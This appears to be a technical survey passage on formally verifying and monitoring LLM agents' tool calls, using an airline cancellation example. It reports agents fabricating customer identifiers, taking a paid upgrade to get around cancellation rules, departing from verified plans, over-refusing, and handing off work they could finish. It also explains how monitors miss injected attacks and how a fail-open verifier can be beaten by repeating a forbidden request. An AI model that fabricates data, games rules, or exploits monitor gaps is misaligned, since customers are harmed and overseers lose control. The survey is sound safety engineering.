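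In VerAct, a language model proposes each action and a separate symbolic program verifies it. Over 28,080 runs with four models, this design succeeded 80.1% of the time with no constraint violations, while guardrails made of generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time. If the evaluation used the verifier's own constraints, the absence of violations means little, for the same reason as in Hong and colleagues' medical test.

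Ramani and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since GPT-5 judged plans better without a formal checker. In their test, however, the language model had to write the formal model, and every mistake in what it wrote counted against the formal method. VerAct leaves the verification to a program, and its constraints include medication limits and financial thresholds, which require bookkeeping that programs do reliably. The airline could sensibly let a program calculate the age of the booking and use a language model only for questions such as whether a passenger's reason concerns the weather.

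### Why a plan can pass and still be unsafe

Soteria's proof relies on the tool contracts, and a contract can be true but incomplete. Suppose the contract for Cancel-Resv states only that the tool cancels the requested reservation, but the tool also cancels a companion's linked booking. The second cancellation does not appear in Soteria's logs, so a plan that never checks the companion's flights can pass.

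The model of the plan can be wrong too, especially if a language model wrote it. If a NuSMV file initially sets $\text{clear}_r$ to true, the model checker will find no violation even in a plan that never checks anything. Agentproof reduces this risk by having a program extract the graph, and Soteria by having the planner write in a formal language.

Some plans have too many possible states to search. Twenty independent true-or-false facts give about a million combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Several agents working at once add more states, because their steps can interleave in many orders. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a model checker to protocols for such teams. Each protocol sets out which agents may send which messages and which may lock a shared file. A language model wrote a protocol for each of 48 tasks and repaired it using the checker's counterexamples.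 All 48 passed, 62.5% of them at the first attempt and the rest within four repairs. The number of states ranged from 30 to 7.7 million, and every check took less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues kept the search finite by limiting how many messages could wait in a queue. The checker reports any run that exceeds this limit as a violation. Bounded model checking gives no such warning about runs longer than its bound, so a developer who forgets the bound may assume that a result of no violations within ten steps also covers longer runs.

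A check can also end without an answer. Dafny may fail to prove a true statement, and He and colleagues gave it ten seconds for each state of the plan. A failure can therefore mean that the plan is unsafe or that the proof was too hard, and if the proof was too hard, the planner may rewrite a safe plan. After eight failed retries, Soteria uses the strongest partly verified plan it has and relies on checks during execution for what it could not verify. This happened for 3 of the 68 plans with sub-plans and 22 of the 60 without. An airline that used only the verifier would have to reject those plans or run them without proof that they were safe.

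Verifying a plan helps only if the agent follows it. He et al. ran Soteria on 50 airline tasks without any checks during execution. Verifying the plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding sub-plans helped far more plans pass verification, but GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations, so most of the remaining violations probably came from agents that departed from their plans. Soteria's strict mode allows only the actions in the verified plan, but it also blocks harmless departures, such as looking up another reservation because the customer asked about it.

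Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in teams of agents. Each agent had its part of the verified protocol in its prompt, and a monitor rejected messages that the protocol didn't define, but nothing forced the agents to take the steps in order. The agents still deadlocked in 8.8% of runs, each waiting for another. But in a comparison that kept everything else the same, the verified protocols cut the share of runs that deadlocked or got stuck in a loop from 31.1% to 14.1%.

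A more restrictive plan is easier to verify but leaves the agent less room to respond to what it finds. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that neither graphs nor traces allow both open-ended planning and a complete check before the plan runs.

### Verifying the software around the model

Departures from the plan stop mattering if the proof makes no assumption about what the model will do. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the software that carries out the model's actions. In their proof, the model is a procedure with no content that may return any action of the permitted type, however foolish or malicious. The argument has two parts:

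1. They describe an ideal version of the software and prove that it keeps to the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. They prove that every step of a detailed model of the real software corresponds to a step of the ideal version, and that safety carries over from one to the other.

Together these show that, for every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and every step $i$,

$$\Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

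is true. The policy $\Pi$ can refer to the state before the step, the action the model asked for, the event that the software actually let through, and the state afterwards. A refused action counts as an event with no effect.

Moon and Varshney applied this method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved that an agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. For the airline, the policy could allow a cancellation of $r$ only if the software's state records a successful check on $r$. The method suits rules about what may happen at the boundary between the agent and other systems, but a developer who also cares whether the task gets done needs another method as well.

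| Airline requirement | Verifying one plan | Verifying the software |
|---|---|---|
| No cancellation before a successful check | Yes, if the agent follows the plan | Yes, whatever the model does |
| A confirmation after every cancellation | Yes, if the agent follows the plan | No, because the model may never send one |
| The plan can't get stuck | Yes | No, because refusing every action is also safe |
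| The agent tells the customer the truth | No | No |

The guarantee depends on complete mediation, which is realistic if the interface is narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof shows only that the agent can run any command. The proof also doesn't cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the software in a sandbox as well.

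The policy itself can still be wrong. A language model wrote the formal specifications, and Moon and Varshney tested them for errors, including rules so weak that unsafe software would satisfy them. For an agent that searches documents, the standard template had no field for the agent's sensitive actions. When the model could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field held vacuously, because there was nothing for it to apply to. The specification still passed every test, and Dafny accepted the proof.

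## Checking each action while the agent runs

A runtime monitor checks each action just before the agent takes it, so it works even when the agent departs from its plan. It also has the real results of earlier calls, whereas a plan verifier has to allow for every possible result. But it finds a problem only when the agent is about to cause it, and by then earlier actions may already have changed something. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

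### From a rule to a monitor

The automaton that a model checker uses to find faults in a plan can also read a run as it happens. At each step, a monitor built this way gives one of three answers about a rule:

- satisfied, if nothing the agent does later can break the rule
- violated, if nothing the agent does later can repair it
- undecided, if the outcome still depends on what comes next.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, which she booked twelve hours ago, and the agent tries to cancel it before checking whether she has flown.

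| Event | Flown-flights rule | 24-hour rule | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up RES123 | undecided | undecided | allow |
| Agent proposes to cancel RES123 | violated | undecided | block |
| Agent proposes to check the flown status | undecided | undecided | allow |
| The check returns "true" | satisfied | undecided | pass on the result |
| Agent proposes to cancel RES123 again | satisfied | undecided | allow |
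| The conversation ends | satisfied | satisfied | none |

After blocking the first cancellation, the monitor deletes it from its record. Otherwise the rule would stay violated, and the agent could never recover by checking. When the agent proposes to check, the rule on flown flights remains undecided, because only the result of the check can show that the passenger hasn't flown. The 24-hour rule stays undecided until the run ends, since a late cancellation would still break it.

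Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a monitor of this kind called ContrAgent. It doesn't build the whole automaton in advance. After each action it rewrites the formula so that only the remaining requirements are left. For the rule on flown flights there are three cases:

- After a successful check, nothing remains to be required, so the formula becomes "true".
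- After a cancellation with no successful check before it, the formula becomes "false", and the monitor blocks the call.
- After anything else, the formula stays as it was.

The time needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. However, rewriting may not immediately show that a formula can no longer be satisfied. For example, if one part of a formula requires another email and a different part forbids all further emails, no continuation can satisfy both, but the formula may not simplify to "false" straight away. ContrAgent never reports a violation of the formula that hasn't occurred, but it may report a real one later than a complete automaton would.

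### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Stopping an agent enforces a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some particular action. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. If $\tau$ is a trace, a rule $\varphi$ is a safety property when

$$\tau \not\models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some beginning } u \text{ of } \tau \text{ has } uv \not\models \varphi \text{ for every continuation } v$$

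In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce only safety properties. "Never cancel before checking" is a safety property because once the agent has cancelled without checking, a later check can't fix the violation. A monitor can prevent the violation by halting the agent just before such a cancellation.

Stopping the agent cannot enforce the rule "after cancelling, eventually send the refund", or $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel}_r \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{refund}_r)$. After the cancellation, the agent may look up ten other bookings and could still send the refund next. The violation therefore becomes certain only when the conversation ends, when there are no actions left to block. Stopping the agent before it sends the refund would cause the violation, because a halted agent can't send one.

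A deadline helps, and the airline can set one by requiring $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel}_r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\text{refund}_r)$, where $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". ContrAgent then tells the agent to send the refund and blocks any other action. For duties without a deadline, it reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still does nothing. Neither method makes the agent act, so if a refund must always follow a cancellation, the airline would do better to have the cancellation tool send it.

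### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a simple language for runtime rules. In this language the airline rule might be:

```
rule @check_before_cancel
trigger
  Cancel-Resv
check
  !cleared_by_earlier_check
enforce
  stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. If all the conditions under "check" are true, the system carries out the response under "enforce", which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider or run a fixed action.

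Each condition is a small Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so the function for the airline rule has to search the run for an earlier check that returned "true" for the same reservation. The difficult part of the rule is therefore ordinary code, which a solver can't test for contradictions as easily as an LTL formula.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In the first, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. For two kinds, the agent's code didn't contain the intended fault. For the other 23, the agent tried to run code 364 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 91%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Because every instruction was meant to be risky, the test doesn't measure how often the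 rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

In the household test, a simulated robot without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving test, cars using AgentSpec obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds.

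People wrote the rules for those tests. When OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote rules from descriptions and examples instead, its rules stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of its rules were too broad. One meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Others were too narrow, such as some rules about sensitive files that covered only the files named in the examples.

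### Checking a tool call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, connect the monitor to the process by which the model writes its tool calls. Their system, Agent-C, has its own language for order in time. The airline rule might read:

```
before(
  cancel_resv(rid=r1), True,
  f:no_flown(rid=r2),
  r1 == r2 && output(f) == "true"
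)
```

This means that every cancellation needs an earlier flown-status check on the same reservation that returned "true". The word "True" on the second line applies the rule to all cancellations, and a condition in its place would limit it to some. Agent-C enforces the rule in five steps:

1. The model writes a tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any current data that the rules refer to, such as who owns an order.
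3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic.
4. A solver called Z3 looks for a way to continue the trace that satisfies all the rules.
5. If the solver finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another, up to a set number of attempts.

If $\tau$ is the trace so far, $a$ the proposed call and $\Psi$ the rules, Agent-C allows $a$ only when

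$$[\![\tau \cdot a]\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!] \text{ is satisfiable}$$

Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can detect a dead end that ContrAgent's rewriting would find only later. Suppose one rule requires an email after every cancellation and another forbids emails to a particular customer. The solver would reject a cancellation for that customer because it would require an email that the agent isn't allowed to send.

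With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty call and have the model rewrite only that part. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C has to send the whole request again. On airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, rewriting only the call used 40% fewer input tokens than resending the request and raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 36.7% to 39.3%.

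Kamath and colleagues prove that each call Agent-C allows leaves the trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. If a duty is still outstanding when the model tries to finish, the run ends in an error state, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. An airline can't rely on that assumption, because passengers may board while an agent is checking their reservations. The solver has a two-minute limit, and the published algorithm discards a call unless the solver confirms that it is compliant, so a timeout could block a safe call.

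### Conformance without completion

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. Their measure of utility counts a task only if the agent completed it and kept the rules, so it corresponds to the safe success rate. These are the results for the 50 ordinary airline tasks:

| Model and monitor | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 35.3% | 17.3% |
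| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 42.8% |

Agent-C's perfect conformance is expected from the proof if the researchers judged the traces by the same formal rules. The utility figures are more informative. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility on the airline tasks despite its violations, while Agent-C had much higher utility on the shop's tasks (53.3% against 37.4%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's lower conformance may partly reflect how they wrote them.

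For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C removed violations from 30% of the runs but raised utility by only 1.5 percentage points. The share of runs that kept the rules without completing the task rose from 28% to about 56%. Most of the prevented violations therefore seem to have become unfinished tasks, though the faulty answer keys in this set make the exact number uncertain. How many tasks go unfinished depends largely on what the agent does after a call is blocked. The tests didn't separately measure how often Agent-C blocked safe calls, so it is unclear how many of the unfinished tasks resulted from those blocks.

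Agent-C helped most clearly when customers asked for something forbidden. In 17 such tasks at the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing 29% of the time on its own and never did it with Agent-C. Agent-C also slowed ordinary shop and airline tasks, on which Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor. Running the agent with Agent-C took only about 3% more graphics memory than running it alone.

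The printed rules also include two apparent mistakes that the proof can't detect. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", even if the card doesn't exist.

The other mistake is in a set of rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted from the written policy. The handwritten rule lets the agent open a customer's details only after it has identified that customer. The printed draft requires only that the agent has identified some customer, so it could identify one person and open another's details. This is the same kind of error as leaving the reservation number out of the airline rule. On the shop's ordinary tasks, the drafted rules scored the same as the handwritten ones, with 100% conformance and 42.1% utility for Qwen3-8B. Customers in those tasks normally ask about their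 own accounts, so the test was unlikely to expose the mistake.

### Separating the agent's duties from its surroundings

An agent can fail because it broke a rule or because other software gave it bad information. ContrAgent uses contracts to tell these cases apart, though they differ from the tool contracts used in plan verification. Each contract has an assumption $A$ about the agent's environment and a guarantee $G$ that the agent must meet, and a run satisfies the contract if $A \rightarrow G$. For the airline, the assumption might be that the flown-status tool returns either "true" or "false", and the guarantee that the agent cancels only after "true". If the tool returns an error message, ContrAgent attributes the problem to the tool.

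Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks for seven kinds of organisation, such as banks and hospitals. Each organisation's procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
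| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the procedures in the prompt worked worst when there were many of them. With ten or more constraints, the agent refused so often that it completed only 18% of permitted tasks, whereas with ContrAgent it completed all of them. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%.

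Xiao and colleagues also ran the same contracts over recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, with less favourable results. False alarms were rare, affecting less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for any model. But the contracts caught only 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs, and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, because correcting the most influential predicate raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain why the live result was so much better, so 98% is probably too optimistic for other collections of rules. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work.

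A formula printed in the paper shows how a contract can be wrong in both directions. The written rule is that after reading untrusted content, the agent must get a new confirmation before sending anything. The formula is equivalent to

$$(\neg\text{send})\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{confirm}$$

A rule that only requires confirmation before the agent sends a message doesn't account for what the agent has read. If the agent gets confirmation and then reads a malicious email, it may send whatever the email instructs, which is a false pass. The rule also stops an agent that has read nothing untrusted from sending a message without confirmation, which is a false block.

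ContrAgent can also audit finished runs, and Xiao and colleagues used it this way on τ²-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another old model, completed 36% of the airline tasks correctly in all four attempts, but 0% when all four attempts also had to follow every rule. The main cause of the drop was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figure was 26%. Reporting only the total would therefore hide the difference between a breach of style like this one and a serious violation, such as cancelling a stranger's flight.

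### Predicting a violation

Some monitors try to warn of a violation before the agent proposes the action that would cause it. The AgentSpec researchers and a fourth colleague introduced one such monitor, ProbGuard, in 2025. According to Xiao and colleagues, it estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold.

A Markov chain shows how such a prediction can work. It is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Let $P(s,s')$ be the share of past runs that went from state $s$ to state $s'$. The probability $p(s)$ of an eventual violation is then

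$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p(s')$$

with $p = 1$ once the agent has broken the rule and $p = 0$ once a run has ended safely.

Imagine that, after looking up a booking, the airline's agent checks the flown status 80% of the time, cancels straight away 15% of the time and otherwise ends the conversation. A quarter of the checks return "false", and the agent wrongly cancels after one in ten of those. The risk after a lookup is

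$$0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.17$$

With a 10% threshold, the monitor warns after every lookup, although 83% of these conversations would have ended safely. With a 20% threshold, it doesn't warn after a lookup, even if the agent's next action is to cancel. The airline would still need an exact monitor to block the cancellation. Prediction could be more useful for duties such as sending a refund, where the exact monitor can't give a verdict until the end.

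The probabilities come from a limited number of past runs, so they have a margin of error. For a single probability estimated from $n$ independent cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $p$ the true probability. To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the airline would need 738 past cases for that one probability. Rare states need much longer records, because few runs pass through them.

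Such a guarantee covers only the error from limited data. It assumes that future runs resemble past ones, with the same model, prompt, tools and kinds of customer, and that the states include everything that affects the agent's next action. Changing the model can break the first assumption. In Kamath and colleagues' airline test without a monitor, Qwen3-32B broke the rules in 65% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 30%. A predictor trained on Qwen3-32B would probably raise far too many alarms about Claude, and one trained on Claude would miss many of Qwen3-32B's violations.

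### Errors that exact monitors still make

An agent can do harm without making a tool call that the monitor could block. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other data that an agent reads. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. Because the runs were recorded, these results don't show what the agent would have done after a block.

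Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these succeeded through the agent's written reply to the user alone. An airline's agent could, for instance, tell a customer that a ticket is refundable when it isn't, and a monitor that checks only tool calls would have nothing to block. In the other 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call that looked normal because its arguments were legitimate.

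Monitors also approve an action before the model has written what comes next. Agent-C's solver checks that some continuation would satisfy the rules, but the agent may not follow it. For example, if the airline requires a replacement booking after a cancellation, the solver can approve the cancellation because a booking is logically possible. If the replacement flight is full, the customer is left with no flight. A plan that checks for seats before cancelling would avoid this, which is one reason to verify the plan as well as monitor the run.

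Using a language model to judge each action makes a monitor more flexible but less reliable. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that compares an agent's actions with a written policy. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, conformance was 69.4% and utility was 17.0%, close to its level with no monitor.

An exact monitor has a similar weakness if a language model determines the value of one of its predicates. Agent-C's rules for changing an order require the customer's approval, which the agent records by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". This tool only adds an entry to the trace and doesn't check what the customer wrote. An agent that misreads "let me think about it" as a yes can record an approval, and the solver will then correctly find that the order change satisfies the rule.

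## Choosing what happens after a violation

Blocking an unsafe action prevents a violation, but it doesn't finish the customer's task or reverse what the agent has already done. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy booking she made three days ago without insurance. The airline's full policy doesn't allow this, but it does let passengers cancel any business-class booking. The agent charges her $300 to upgrade the booking to business class, then tries to cancel it without checking whether she has flown. He et al. recorded an agent taking almost the same steps. The monitor blocks the cancellation because the agent didn't check first. The upgrade has already gone through because it broke no formal rule, and we assume the airline's software can't refund upgrade fees.

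### Seven responses to one blocked call

| Response | What it needs | What it costs | What it leaves behind here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the call | A monitor | The task may go unfinished | The customer has paid $300 and still has the booking |
| Block it and ask for a revision | A reason that the agent can act on | More model calls, perhaps in a loop | The result depends on the agent's next proposal |
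| Substitute a compliant action | A program that can find one | The agent has less choice, and the program may choose badly | The system checks the flown status, but the $300 is gone |
| Replan | A planner that knows which steps have already happened | A new plan and a new check of it | The agent explains that it can't cancel, but the $300 is gone |
| Ask a person | Staff with authority and an accurate account of the run | Waiting time and wages | Nothing changes until someone decides, but that person can refund the $300 |
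| Undo earlier steps | A reversing action for each step | Extra calls, which can also fail | The booking is in economy again, but the $300 is gone |
| Stop the run | A way to halt the agent | The whole task | The same as a block, and the customer gets no explanation |

In 2024, Yang, Raman and colleagues pointed out in *Plug in the Safety Chip* that a model is likely to follow a blocked action with a similar one if it isn't told what was wrong. Their system for household robots has GPT-4 explain which rule the action broke and then asks the agent for another action. On simulated tasks with everyday objects, robots using formal translations of the rules that experts had checked completed 98% of tasks and never broke a rule. Robots that only had the rules in their prompts followed them on 56% of tasks. When nobody had corrected the formal translations, mistakes in them lowered the system's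 completion rate to 88% and its safety rate to 94%.

An explanation can also lead an agent to fix the wrong problem. If the message mentions only the missing check, the agent can run the check, look up the upgraded booking again and complete the forbidden workaround without breaking a formal rule. Automatically replacing the blocked call with the missing check has the same weakness. Agent-C finds substitutes by having the model rewrite the call until a solver accepts it, which guarantees only that the new call satisfies the formal rules.

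A step is easy to undo if it is part of a database transaction that the software hasn't committed. Otherwise the airline needs a second action to make up for the first, such as refunding a charge. Some actions have no such counterpart. An agent can't unsend an email, and an economy seat it gave up may have gone to another passenger.

In this example only a member of staff can return the $300, but she relies on the summary the agent writes when it hands the case over. If the summary leaves out the upgrade, she won't know about the fee. Agents also hand over work they could finish themselves. In tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 without a safeguard made the required change in only 57% of the shop tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 tasks to a person. In one of those 23, it had already identified the customer, the order and the product for an exchange before it handed the task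 over.

Stopping makes sense when no permitted action can finish the task. Yang and colleagues gave a real robot three tasks that contradicted its safety rules. Their system stopped before the robot did anything unsafe, whereas two agents without it kept trying and broke the rules.

The airline could have avoided the loss altogether by stopping the upgrade, either with a rule against changing a booking the customer has asked to cancel or with a check of the whole plan before the first charge.

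### Failing open and failing closed

The airline also has to decide what happens when the check gives no usable answer, for example because a solver times out, a tool is down, or the agent keeps proposing the same forbidden action. A system fails open if it then allows the action and fails closed if it refuses. The electric lock on a fire exit should fail open in a power cut, while the lock on a vault should fail closed.

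Agent-C fails closed, because it discards any call that its solver hasn't confirmed. The system in *The Verifier Tax* fails open, because after three rejections in one turn it automatically accepts the agent's last proposal. An agent can therefore get a forbidden cancellation through by proposing it repeatedly. Soteria combines the two approaches. If it can't verify a plan within its retry limit, it uses the plan anyway, but its monitor still blocks any action that would break a formal rule.

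Failing closed works less well for duties. MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' system, blocks an agent from finishing until it has done every required action. But the agent could keep making useless calls until it reached its limit. In one set of tests, where agents could make 40 calls, MENTOR stopped blocking them after 25, even if duties remained.

The right choice depends on the action. For the airline, a cancellation should fail closed and go to a person, because the customer may lose her seat for good. Looking up a flight timetable could fail open. The choice is less clear for looking up a customer's details, which changes nothing in the database but could reveal personal data to a stranger.

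### Blocking and revising with small models

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and colleagues measured what happens when a verifier blocks an action and asks the agent to revise it. They recorded 2,970 runs on τ-bench, covering 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. The agents were two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with about 20 and 9 billion parameters. Each model worked in three ways:

- alone, with no check on its tool calls
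- with a planner and a verifier that looked for general mistakes
- with a planner and a verifier that also had the company's rules in its instructions.

The same model played every role, so the verifier had the same weights as the agent and probably overlooked many of the same problems. After each run, a program searched the record for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using invented data. The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate (SSR).

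| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

These agents almost never achieved safe success, and a verifier of this kind barely helped. SSR was between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier and between 0% and 5.3% with one. The paper's title refers to a trade-off between safety and success, but adding a verifier didn't lower SSR in any row of the table, so the study doesn't show that enforcement reduced safe success.

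Runs with a verifier used between 2 and 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as runs without one.

Agents usually failed a task after having an action rejected. They completed about a quarter of these tasks in the airline setting and 6% to 17% in the shop setting, including tasks where they broke a rule. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents can't find a compliant alternative after a block. However, the same agents had similar success rates across all tasks, so much of the failure may be due to weak agents rather than the blocks.

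More attempts probably wouldn't have helped. Over 95% of the verifier's rejections came singly, so the agent's next proposal usually passed. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and in each of those the verifier gave the same reason all three times. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had stopped after the third rejection instead of accepting the action, only one run changed from success to failure.

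In the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals, but more than nine in ten of the model's runs there still contained a fabricated identifier, such as an invented customer name or order number. Automatic acceptance was too rare to explain this. A likelier cause is an instruction in the verifier's prompt to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so a search for an invented customer would pass. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share his details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

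Fabricated identifiers were the most common violation for both models in both sets of tasks. Sah and colleagues suggest rejecting any identifier that no earlier tool call returned, but didn't test this. Such a rule would need an exception for reservation numbers that the customer provides.

The program that counted violations may have been too strict. In an airline run that the paper presents as a safe recovery, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the record showed that more than 24 hours had passed. The verifier blocked the refund. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and transferred him to a person. The benchmark gave the run full credit. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B and the verifier had the airline's rules, and the paper reports an SSR of zero for that combination. Unless this run came from outside the main experiment, the program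 must have counted it as a violation. One possible reason is that the customer supplied his own reservation number, and the paper's definition of invented data includes any identifier that the agent didn't retrieve from the system. If so, the true SSR could be considerably higher.

### Using a verified plan to recover

He and colleagues designed Soteria to let an agent continue after a block. The agent sees its plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive. For example, if the airline's check shows that a booking was made 26 hours ago, the flowchart drops the branch that cancels the booking and keeps the one that refuses the cancellation.

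When the monitor blocks a call, recovery works as follows:

1. The agent receives the reason, such as "check the flown status of this reservation first".
2. It consults the flowchart for the next permitted step or another branch.
3. If the plan offers no alternative, the agent works out what to do from the plan and the reason for the block.

If Soteria couldn't prove that the plan satisfies a rule, the agent also gets a warning about that rule in advance. Outside strict mode, the flowchart is only guidance.

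He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for the shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands. They compared it with using no safeguard and with three other safeguards: AgentSpec, a language model that judges each call, and a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed while satisfying every formal rule.

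| Model | Airline: no safeguard | Airline: best other safeguard | Airline: Soteria | Shop: no safeguard | Shop: best other safeguard | Shop: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |

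Across all three sets of tasks, Soteria scored 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative. It also reached 100% conformance with every model, whereas no alternative exceeded 93%. As with Agent-C, perfect conformance was to be expected, because the formulas Soteria enforced also defined what counted as a violation. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

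These results include evidence that enforcement can reduce safe success. In the shop, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.5% without a safeguard and between 29.8% and 38.6% with the other three safeguards. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a safeguard and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria still had the higher safe score there, because Opus broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed without a safeguard.

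Most of these figures come from one run per task, and Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec may be smaller than it appears in the table. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In that test, Soteria had three attempts to repair each plan instead of its usual eight.

Soteria was also expensive in conversations, because it made a new plan each time the customer replied. An airline or shop task cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with the same model and no safeguard. Toolathlon tasks needed only one plan each, and on these Soteria cost less than running without a safeguard for all four models, partly because the agents wasted fewer steps.

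### Why the results differ so much

The agents in the Soteria study and *The Verifier Tax* performed very differently even before anyone added a safeguard, so Soteria's success may not mean that a verified plan solves the recovery problem in *The Verifier Tax*. On airline tasks, He and colleagues' models had safe success rates of 28% to 52% by that study's own measure, while those in Sah and colleagues' study had rates below 1%. Stronger models probably account for part of this gap. The studies also set different limits on run length, with 100 steps for He and colleagues' agents and 15 or 30 turns for Sah and colleagues' small models.

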